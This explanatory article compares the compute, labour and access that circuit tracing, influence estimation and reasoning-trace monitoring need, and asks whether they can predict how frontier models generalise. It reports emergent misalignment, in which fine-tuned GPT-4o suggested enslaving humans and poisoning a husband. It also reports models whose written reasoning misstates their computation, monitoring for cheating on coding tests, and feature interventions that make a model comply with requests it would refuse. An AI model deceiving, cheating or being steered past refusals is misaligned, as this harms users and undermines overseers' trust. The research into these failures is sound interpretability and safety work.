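# What it costs to predict how frontier AI models generalise: circuit analysis, influence estimation and reading reasoning traces compared

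## What are the three methods, and what would it mean to predict generalisation?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train a network of billions of adjustable numbers on a very large body of text rather than writing its behaviour by hand, so they have to study the finished model to find out what it does. Researchers have three main methods for explaining why a model behaves as it does: tracing the circuits inside it, estimating which training data shaped it, and reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. The methods differ a good deal in the computing power, skilled labour and private material they need, especially on frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

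Developers would most like to use these methods to forecast how a model will generalise, meaning how it will behave on kinds of input that its training did not cover. The record of such forecasts is poor. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) write that their research community has "repeatedly been surprised" by how models generalise, and they conclude from their own experiments that generalisation "remains hard to predict".

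### Weights, gradients and the stages of training

The network's weights are its adjustable numbers, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The network processes each prompt through a stack of layers, and the intermediate results, which differ from prompt to prompt, are its activations. Training changes the weights. For each training example, software measures how far the model's output is from the target (the loss) and calculates how a small change to each weight would raise or lower that loss. This list of numbers, one per weight, is the gradient. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps in the direction that lowers the loss.

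In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with the answers the developer wants. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, said the two amounts of data were "many orders of magnitude apart" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts rather than learning from target answers. A grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Developers now use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace (or chain of thought) before they answer.

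### Circuit analysis, influence estimation and trace reading

Circuit analysis uses a model's weights and a single prompt to map the intermediate steps between the prompt and the output. Raw activations are hard to interpret one by one, so researchers first train an auxiliary network that re-describes them as features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. A circuit is a group of features together with their effects on one another. For *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers asked the company's model Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found features for "Dallas is in Texas" feeding into features for "the capital of Texas is Austin". To check the map, they replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the output changed from Austin to Sacramento. The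 method gives only a partial account of how a model got from one prompt to its output, since Anthropic says the maps capture a fraction of the computation even on short prompts and may contain artefacts of the tools.

Influence estimation takes a model's weights, a set of training documents and one output, and estimates how much more or less likely that output would have been if each document had counted for more in training or been left out. Removing a document and retraining the model would give the exact answer, but Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call this intractable for any interesting number of documents, so they use gradients instead. Roughly, a document scores high if a training step on it would also make the output more likely, after a correction for how sharply the loss curves in different directions.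 They ranked five million documents this way for two models made by Cohere. For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the most influential documents. For simple mathematics it almost never did, but the top documents often showed how to do the same kind of calculation.

Trace reading needs only text. A monitor, usually a second language model, reads the reasoning trace, sometimes along with the model's actions and final answer, and returns a judgement, such as that the model is cheating on a coding test or relied on a hint. The aim is to learn what the written reasoning reveals about the model's conduct in that run. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that traces should be informative because reinforcement learning favours those that help the model reach a high-scoring result. But the text may not match the computation. When Anthropic's researchers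 asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but they could find no sign of that calculation in its features.

### The emergent misalignment experiment

Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues reported the standard example of unforeseen generalisation in a preprint in February 2025 and in *Nature* in January 2026. They had been studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. For one test, they fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 programming requests, each followed by code with a security hole. Nothing in the data marked the code as unsafe.

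The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as it had been trained to, over 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's press release. It also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. For example, it proposed that AI should enslave humans when asked for philosophical thoughts, and it suggested poisoning a husband when asked about a tiresome one. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

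The 20% figure comes from only eight selected questions, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. On a larger group of questions the rate was 5.9%, as Quanta Magazine reported. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that reported rates change with the questions, the judge and the thresholds. They define emergent misalignment more strictly than most, as an increase in misaligned behaviour that results from fine-tuning, appears on prompts outside the training domain, has content outside that domain, and reflects a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. Under this definition, a model that has learned from bad medical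 advice and gives more bad medical advice does not qualify.

Models fine-tuned on secure code did not go wrong in this way. Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code mostly did not either, provided the request presented it as material for a security course. The code is nearly identical in the two insecure-code datasets, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley's group also compared the insecure-code models with jailbroken models, which are fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests. The insecure-code models gave malicious answers to innocuous questions much more often, yet the model had refused when the researchers asked it for a napalm recipe. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect on GPT-4o with their own code data, a stricter grader and 44 test prompts. The matching secure code again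 produced no misalignment.

Model size seems to affect emergent misalignment, but not in a simple way. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed it at lower rates than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the question asked for code. For the newer GPT-4.1 the rate was 50%, according to *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*, from the Colombian news site Pulzo. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with the cases concentrated among the very large ones, and finds that stopping training earlier usually avoids it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that the behaviour is sensitive even to trivial details such as the length of the training responses. Predicting emergent misalignment would therefore also have meant predicting when it does not appear.

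### Detection, explanation and prediction

People tend to describe three different achievements as understanding a model. Detection means establishing what a model is doing in the run being examined. Explanation means finding the cause of a known behaviour. Predicting generalisation means stating, before any test, how a model will behave on new kinds of input or after a future training step.

Emergent misalignment was easy to detect once someone asked the right questions, but explanations came later. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning, ranked them by how much their activity had risen, and tested the top candidates by strengthening or weakening each in turn. The feature that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. They propose that the model learns many personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning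 on bad answers strengthens a malicious one because this makes those answers more likely. Domingues and colleagues list rival accounts, which emphasise the intent implied by the data or properties of the training process, and consider the matter open. All of this work began with a behaviour that Betley's group had already found. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result.

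The field's use of the word "predict" can be confusing. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to "predict" properties of a model's behaviour, but the trace and the behaviour come from the same run, so this is detection. Wang and colleagues write that their persona feature can predict whether a model will be misaligned, but they measure it after fine-tuning rather than before. The measurement can still be a useful early warning when ordinary tests have found nothing.

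Li and colleagues present a harder case. They argue that emergent misalignment is predictable because the prompts that draw the most malicious answers after fine-tuning are those whose activations in the original model lie closest to those of the training data. These activations are available before fine-tuning, but Li and colleagues computed the correlation using the fine-tuned models' answers. They also display it for the layer where it was strongest, though it holds across many layers. Someone could use this regularity to make a prediction, but they would have to specify the model, the data and the prompts, and write down their forecast before seeing the answers.

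*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns this requirement into an exact task. A forecaster receives a target model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of failure, such as deception. It must give the probability that fine-tuning will raise the rate of that failure by a statistically significant amount, and by more than harmless fine-tuning would. The paper also shows why high accuracy can mean little. Only about 22% of the combinations in its test set led to the failure, so a forecaster that always answered "no" would be right about 78% of the time.

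A prediction does not require an explanation. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes influence scores that identify the training examples which raise or lower misalignment, but reports finding no convincing account of what those examples have in common.

### What each method would have had to show in advance

Suppose that a research team had held the 6,000 insecure-code examples in January 2025 and had not yet trained on them.

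To use circuit analysis, the team would have had to find a feature for malicious characters in the original GPT-4o and show that strengthening it made both the flawed code and hostile answers to unrelated questions more likely. It would then have needed a reason to think that fine-tuning would strengthen this feature and not something narrower, such as a habit of leaving user input unchecked. I think this last step is the hard one, because a circuit map describes a model with fixed weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) has since reported evidence of about the right kind, though the researchers already knew what they were looking for. It reports a small group of directions that exist before fine-tuning, and a link to broad misalignment in the first gradient step that varies with the intent behind the data.

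To use influence estimation, the team would have had to start from an answer that no model had yet given. Influence scores apply to a particular output, so someone would have had to write, for example, a malicious reply to a question about the model's wishes, then calculate whether training on the insecure code would make that reply more likely. The same calculation would have had to give a result near zero for the secure code and for the security-course version. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a similar test of whether the gradients of insecure-code examples align with those of harmful answers, but the harmful answers come from models that had already become misaligned. The estimate may also differ from the actual effect of training, because a gradient describes one very small step and fine-tuning takes many. Retraining shows whether it does. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranks the examples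 by score, removes those at the top or the bottom, trains again and measures the result.

Trace reading is the weakest of the three methods here, because GPT-4o does not write a reasoning trace unless prompted, and no trace from the original model could record the effects of training that had not happened. The team could have asked the model to reason about how the training would change it, or read traces partway through training. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward insecure code in a version of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the traces afterwards sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. If a monitor had found such remarks on coding tasks, and someone had then forecast bad answers about health before asking the model any health questions, that would have been a real prediction.

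Something a little like this did happen before Betley's group tested the fine-tuned model on unrelated questions. They asked it to rate its own alignment, and it gave itself 40 out of 100. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that this was when they began to take the possibility seriously. The rating was little more than a hint, because it came after training and didn't identify a particular behaviour.

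### Four kinds of cost

Any comparison of the methods has to distinguish four resource requirements. The first, fixed compute, is the computing a team must do once per model before it can ask its first question. It includes training the auxiliary network for circuit analysis and estimating the curvature of the loss for influence scores. The second, marginal compute, is what each further prompt, query or trace adds. The balance between the two determines whether a method suits a few important questions or a constant stream of them. Engineers measure both in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or in hours on a chip such as Nvidia's H100. Assuming 50% efficiency, an H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so one H100-hour is 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

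Expert labour is the time that skilled people spend choosing questions, interpreting features or documents, and checking whether apparent causes are real. Cheaper chips do not reduce this time, although other models can take over some of the work.

Access differs from the other requirements because money may not buy it. Circuit analysis and influence estimation both require the model's weights, and influence estimation also requires the training data. Trace reading requires the raw trace, which developers often withhold. Wang and colleagues trained their auxiliary network on GPT-4o's activations over a portion of its pretraining data, which they could do because they worked at OpenAI. A researcher elsewhere would have needed the company's permission, whatever their budget.

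## What does it cost to trace circuits in a large model?

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented procedure for tracing circuits. The Anthropic team applied it to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The team first has to train an auxiliary network, called a cross-layer transcoder, which takes a great deal of computing. Analysing each short prompt then takes little computing but hours of a skilled person's time.

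### From a prompt to a tested circuit

Almost all large language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to the residual stream in two stages. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Then a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's numbers separately. The transcoder imitates these MLPs, using features in place of neurons.

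At each layer ℓ, the transcoder's encoder turns the residual stream x into feature activations a. Its decoder then adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier layers, to approximate the MLP's true output y:

```
a[ℓ] = JumpReLU( W_enc[ℓ] · x[ℓ] )
ŷ[ℓ] = sum over k ≤ ℓ of  W_dec[k→ℓ] · a[k]
```

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero, so most features are inactive on most tokens. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

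```
loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ[ℓ] − y[ℓ]‖²  +  λ · Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh( c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a[ℓ,i] )
```

The first part penalises poor imitation. The second penalises every active feature i, and because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is nearly the same for each one. The settings λ and c control the size of the penalty and how soon it levels off. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. It still had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

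Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model", but its errors build up from layer to layer. On test prompts of moderate difficulty, the best version for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original model produced on that prompt, and add back the transcoder's errors. The local model reproduces the original output exactly. The direct effect of one feature on another is also linear in this model, so the input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network.

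Freezing attention means the graph can't show why the model moved information from one token to another. When Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to a feature marking the correct option but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

The next step is to compute the attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the leftover errors and the most likely output tokens. The weight of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the slope of the second feature's input with respect to that activation. A backward pass, the same kind of calculation that produces gradients in training, computes the slopes from all earlier nodes to one target node, so the software runs one pass per target.

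Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes them. It takes absolute values, scales the edges entering each node to sum to 1, and puts them in a matrix A. It then adds up influence along paths of every length:

```
B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I
```

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. This leaves about one node in ten and one edge in 500.

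A researcher then has to work out what the remaining features mean, by looking at texts that activate them and the tokens they promote, and group those with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". After grouping, the graph for this prompt has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter.

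Finally, the researcher tests this reading on the original model, because the local replacement model may reach the same output by a different mechanism. The researcher usually sets a supernode's features to the opposite of their normal values and checks whether later features and the output change as the graph implies. When the team did this to the features for a final digit of 6 while Haiku was adding 36 and 59, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as though the model had added 9 to 9 in the last column. However, suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, where the same logic would suggest 92.

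### The computing bill for a transcoder

The cost of training a transcoder follows from its size. Suppose it has F features in total, spread evenly over L layers, and the residual stream holds d numbers per token. Each feature needs one encoder vector of length d. It also needs a decoder vector for its own layer and for each later one. That makes L vectors for a feature in the first layer and one for a feature in the last, or (L + 1)/2 on average. Ordinary dense training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For T training tokens, the total is therefore

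```
C ≈ 6 · T · F · d · (1 + (L + 1)/2)
```

The formula can be checked against Ameisen and colleagues' cost estimates for two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It can also be compared with an actual run in *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source training library and uses it on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B.

| Model studied | L | d | F | T | Transcoder parameters | Formula | Reported cost |
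|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | 2 million | 1 billion | 67 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 210 H100-hours (estimate) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3,584 | 5 million | 3 billion | 403 billion | 7.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 3,844 H100-hours (estimate) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 1.05 million | 300 million | 20 billion | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 20 H100-hours | 136 H100-hours (measured) |

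The formula gives results about 5% above both of Anthropic's estimates. It also shows that the method needs so much compute because the transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters would have about 400 billion parameters.

The measured run took 17 hours on eight H100s, nearly seven times as long as the formula implies at 50% efficiency, assuming that training went through the data once. Time spent loading data and passing results between chips may account for much of the gap. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a cross-layer transcoder needs more network bandwidth per chip than a transcoder that handles each layer separately, by a factor equal to the number of layers in the model. Their 50% figure better reflects the efficiency of a well-resourced laboratory than what a university group should expect.

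Anthropic reports that its largest Haiku run used 30 million features and about 16 billion tokens, but it has not published the run's total compute or Haiku's width or number of layers. Multiplying features by tokens gives 32 times the figure for the Gemma 2 9B estimate. If Haiku had the same dimensions as Gemma 2 9B, the run would have taken about 123,000 H100-hours. This is only an illustration, and a wider or deeper model would need more.

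The computing needed also rises steeply with the level of detail. Anthropic increased training steps almost in proportion to the number of features, so doubling the features nearly quadruples the computing. Adding features improves the graphs, but with diminishing gains. The 18-layer model's largest transcoder had a third as many features as Haiku's but about half the reconstruction error, which suggests that bigger models need many more features for the same coverage.

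Giving each feature a decoder for its own layer only takes less compute. The bracket in the formula is then 2, compared with 22.5 for a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 9B, so the same number of features takes about an eleventh of the compute. But this per-layer design needs many more features to do equally well. Ameisen and colleagues found that with equal compute, the cross-layer version was better on some measures and comparable on others. The cross-layer version also gives people less to read. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. On another, the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. Some of the extra compute therefore saves researchers time, though the shorter graphs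 can also hide steps that the original model takes.

The fixed cost also includes describing the features once training is done. Draye and colleagues call this a major bottleneck. Their software runs the encoder over a large body of text (10 million tokens, for example), saves the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and can use a language model to write a description from them. With 30 million features, a complete set would require 30 million descriptions.

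### Storing what the model computes

The formula doesn't include running the original model to collect its activations. One forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so for Gemma 2 9B this adds less than 1% to the training compute. Storing and transferring the activations is harder, because a cross-layer transcoder learns from the input and output of every MLP in the model.

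Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the largest open release of interpretability tools, covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind reported that producing the tools involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters. Those totals include many sparse autoencoders (networks that re-describe activations at one point in the model) and single-layer transcoders, as well as the multi-layer tools. The *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. These transcoders have 256,000 or 512,000 features. For the larger models, the nearest equivalent covers only four layers.

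Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes the same problem on a model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wanted to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open reasoning model. Simply attaching recording code to the model would have collected activations at only 100 tokens a second, so 3 billion tokens would have taken nearly a year.

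Its engineers modified SGLang, a program for serving large models quickly. They copied each activation to a spare area of the chip's memory so the model could keep running while other processes moved the data to disk. They also recorded activations only on existing text, without having the model generate any, which let the chips process many tokens at once. A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second this way. Ten such machines would need about six hours, or 480 GPU-hours, and the compressed data took up about 33 terabytes.

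So extracting activations from a very large model is feasible, but Goodfire saved them from only one layer and did not trace circuits. Kimi K2 has 61 layers. Storing the inputs and outputs of all its MLPs for the same text, at the same compression, would take about 4 petabytes. Ameisen and colleagues note that the model does no more arithmetic when every layer is recorded than when one is. But there is more data to move, and Goodfire might not be able to maintain its speed with a hundred times as much.

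Draye and colleagues cut the activation data for their Llama run from about 20 terabytes to about 4 by storing each number in 8 bits and compressing the result. The rounding introduced a 12.5% error into the activations, on top of any error from the transcoder.

### How much sparse arithmetic saves

Most of the arithmetic in the formula is wasted, because the decoder multiplies its weights by every feature's activation and nearly all of those activations are zero. Sparse kernels, which are low-level routines that skip the zeros, avoid much of this work. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that sparse kernels could reduce the number of operations by a factor of up to L/2, but had not implemented them. For Gemma 2 9B that would be a factor of 21, which would cut the estimate of 3,844 H100-hours to about 180. In practice, communication between chips would probably limit the speedup before it reached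 that factor. The usual way of training JumpReLU is also an obstacle, because it sends learning signals through inactive features as well as active ones, and a sparse kernel would skip the inactive ones.

McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels to reduce computation. With a fixed number of features per layer, adding layers increases both the number of features and the number of layers each one writes to, so dense computation grows with the square of the depth. With sparse kernels, it grew roughly in proportion to depth. They saved more time by assembling the starting weights of multi-layer tools from single-layer ones they had already trained, leaving out features that duplicated earlier ones. They still describe the multi-layer tools as needing much more compute, which may be why the cross-layer transcoders stop at 1 billion parameters.

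The time CLT-Forge saves depends on how far training has progressed. For each token, its sparse routine looks up only the active features. With a dictionary of the size Draye and colleagues used on Llama, this is faster than dense arithmetic when fewer than about 100 features are active. In that run, the count had fallen below 100 by a third of the way through training. If the software switched to the sparse routine at about that point, the first third ran at the dense speed, so the whole run could not have been much more than three times faster than with dense arithmetic alone.

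A laboratory can also spread the cost over several versions of a model. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took the autoencoders trained on the pretrained models and fine-tuned them on conversations, which works because most features carry over. If that holds for cross-layer transcoders on frontier models, a laboratory would not have to pay the full fixed cost again after a modest update to a model.

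### Computing a graph for each prompt

Once the transcoder is in place, the software can produce a graph for any prompt that fits in memory. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a free library that does this on a single GPU for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion. Because a transcoder is often much larger than the model, the library leaves most of it on disk and loads the parts it needs. Users can also trace small models on the Neuronpedia website without writing code or owning a GPU. The library does not train transcoders, so the fixed cost of training them remains.

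The compute needed for a graph grows with the number of active features, because each one needs a backward pass. If a model with 9 billion parameters has 235 active features per token, as Haiku does, a 50-token prompt has nearly 12,000 active features. At two operations per parameter per token for each backward pass, the graph takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about 20 seconds on an H100. That operation count is somewhat high, because the backward passes skip the MLPs.

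The total compute grows with the square of the prompt's length, because a longer prompt has more active features and each backward pass has more tokens to cover. On the same assumptions, a 1,000-token prompt would take over two H100-hours and a 10,000-token prompt about 235, which is more than Anthropic's estimate for training the whole Gemma 2 2B transcoder. That much compute would be needed to explain just one output token, and a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers.

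The software can avoid most of this by building only the important part of the graph. It starts from the output, finds the nodes with the greatest influence on it, traces back from those, and stops after a set number of nodes. This makes graphs for longer prompts practical, but anything beyond the limit appears as unexplained error.

### Hours of reading

For short prompts, the main expense is human labour. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a LessWrong post, cites a similar estimate of about two hours for an experienced circuit tracer, from a Neuronpedia podcast. The post's author, who lacked that experience, printed out activations and annotated them by hand over several days. At two to three hours each, a hundred short prompts would take a specialist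 five to eight working weeks. On the assumptions above, an H100 would compute the hundred graphs in about half an hour.

Pruning a graph leaves less to read, but it can't go very far without discarding the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs pruned to different degrees for another made-up acronym. One with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, meaning roughly that features rather than unexplained errors accounted for 87% of the inputs to the important nodes. The default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and cutting to 27 nodes lowered the score to 0.58. Many graphs are far bigger, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning.

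Grouping the features is slow because several of them usually share one role. The team took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the cases, so a person had to decide which features belonged together. Automatic clustering did not group them adequately. The researchers sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

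Human labels are not very reliable either. In the work on addition, the team could check each feature against every possible pair of two-digit numbers, and found that they had made many mistakes when labelling from example texts alone. For example, they had labelled a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9" as "a sum ending in 5". Features related to refusal or deception can't be checked this completely, and a wrong label there would matter more.

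The time per useful result must also be higher than the time per graph, since some graphs explain nothing. Ameisen and colleagues found that in many cases a graph was "essentially useless" because it did not account for attention. In another case, a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see the features for refusal but not what had triggered them. The transcoder is least accurate on unusual prompts like this one, which are also the prompts where a forecast of new behaviour would be most useful.

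Studying connections that hold for all prompts could avoid the labour of drawing a new graph for each one. The transcoder's weights contain such connections, and they would need to be read only once per model. This worked for addition, where the researchers could limit themselves to the few thousand features that matter, but in general they found the connections hard to understand. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so many pairs that are never active together still have strong weights between them, and those weights have no effect on what the model does.

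### Agents that read the graphs

Since 2025, several groups have tried to use language models instead of people to interpret circuits. In April 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues wrote in *ADAG* that all previous circuit tracing had relied on ad hoc human interpretation of each feature's role. Their system describes attribution graphs automatically.

Probe prompting is a method for the labelling step. The workflow in the LessWrong post proposes concepts that might explain a graph, measures how closely each feature follows them, and groups features by this measured behaviour instead of by how similar they look. Birardi and Paulo develop the approach in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. They object that existing tools label features from a general collection of texts and often don't test the labels by intervening on the model. Measuring a feature on purpose-made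 prompts is closer to what the Anthropic team did with addition, and should catch the same sort of mistake, provided the right concept is among those proposed.

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), accepted at two workshops of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes the most ambitious system. A user asks a question in ordinary language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. A group of AI agents then follows connections through the graph over several steps and can strengthen or weaken features to test an idea. The agents are off-the-shelf models with no special training, and each new kind of task needs only written instructions and suitable tools.

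Tan and colleagues tested the system on three tasks that stand in for real safety work. In the first, the agents had to detect spurious features in the circuits behind a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. In the second, they had to recover hidden knowledge from models fine-tuned to keep it secret, as in the game Taboo. In the third, they had to find interventions on features that would make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. On all three, the system did as well as or better than task-specific methods that did not use the graph.

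This is good evidence that agents can extract something useful from a graph without an expert's help. It is weaker evidence that circuit tracing is worth its fixed cost, because a method that only performs as well as the alternatives has the added expense of a transcoder, which they don't need. It also doesn't show how many expert hours the agents replace. Measuring that would require giving specialists and agents the same graphs, recording the time each took, and checking both sets of explanations by intervening on the model.

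## What does it cost to trace behaviour back to training data?

Influence estimation needs no transcoder or labelled features. Its compute goes mainly to processing the training data, because the standard method calculates a gradient for every document that might have influenced the behaviour. Doing this for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much arithmetic as training the model did. Most of the technical work since 2023 has tried to reduce this computation, or to do it once and reuse the results.

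### What the formula calculates

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers adopted them in 2017. Suppose a model has trained weights θ, and someone wants to know how a training document z affected a measurable quantity f(θ). For language models, f is usually the log-probability of a particular completion after a particular prompt, which together make up the query. The influence of z on f is

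```
I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)
```

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on document z, and training on z would push the weights in the opposite direction. H is the Hessian, a matrix with one row and one column per weight that records how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions where the loss curves sharply and enlarges it where the loss is nearly flat. The damping term λI, where I is the identity matrix, adds a small constant to the diagonal of H so that the inverse exists and no direction is enlarged enormously. ∇f(θ) is how the completion's log-probability changes with each weight, and multiplying by it gives a single number. A positive score means that counting z more heavily in training would make the completion more likely.

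The formula comes from giving z a small extra weight ε in the training objective. This moves the lowest point of the loss by approximately −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ), and the chain rule then gives the change in f.

This assumes that training reached a single lowest point, which doesn't happen with a large network. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore replaced H with the Gauss-Newton approximation, which has no negative curvature. Their scores describe how the weights would shift if training also penalised moving them far from their present values. The approximation treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its weights, so it can't represent learning that needs several layers to change together, such as forming a new circuit.

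### The cost of the curvature

The model Grosse and colleagues studied at Anthropic had 52 billion parameters, so the full H would have 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Older methods avoided writing H down by approximating the product of its inverse and the query's gradient in a series of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient. An accurate answer often took thousands of steps, and the whole process had to be repeated for each query.

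Grosse and colleagues used an approximation that needs less computation, called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer's weights as independent of the other layers' weights, which leaves one block of H per weight matrix. It then builds each block from two much smaller tables, one showing how the inputs to the matrix vary together and the other showing how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its block of H would have 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, while the two tables have 285 million in total. EK-FAC finds the main directions of these tables and then measures the curvature along each combined direction separately, which is the "eigenvalue correction".

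The team fits EK-FAC once per model, and each query then needs only some matrix multiplications. In tests on small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model, the scores were about as accurate as those of the older iterative method and took at most a tenth of the time to calculate.

EK-FAC still uses a lot of memory. For the matrix above, the stored tables are 5.25 times the size of the weights. To fit the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues split each small table into two independent blocks, which halved the memory needed for those tables. They also left out attention and analysed only the MLP weights. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this second shortcut on a model with about 1.6 million parameters. Leaving out attention cut the scoring time from 3.6 to 2.6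 seconds and reduced accuracy somewhat, but fitting the curvature still took just over an hour.

### The cost of the gradients

Solving the curvature problem exposes a larger one. Calculating a document's gradient takes the same six operations per parameter per token as training on it. For a model with N parameters and a corpus of D tokens, one gradient pass over the corpus therefore costs

```
C ≈ 6 · N · D
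```

which is also the usual estimate for training the model in the first place. Grosse and colleagues put this at millions of dollars for the models of 2023, and a simple implementation would repeat the whole pass for each query.

Measured runs roughly agree with the formula. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) calculated gradients for 2.2 million fine-tuning examples on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, after cutting each example to at most 1,024 tokens. The formula gives 53 H100-hours if every example reaches that limit. The pass took about 68 hours on one H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but more memory. For Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, they used 3.8 million examples of at most 512 tokens. The formula gives 454 H100-hours. The run took less, 180 hours on two H200s (360 chip-hours), presumably because many examples were shorter than the limit.

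### Searching less of the corpus

Choosing candidate documents with an ordinary text search can reduce the compute needed. Grosse and colleagues tried TF-IDF, which scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains and gives rare words more weight. They kept the 10,000 best matches for each query and calculated gradients only for those. With 512-token sequences and a 52-billion-parameter model, that comes to about 0.9 H100-hours per query.

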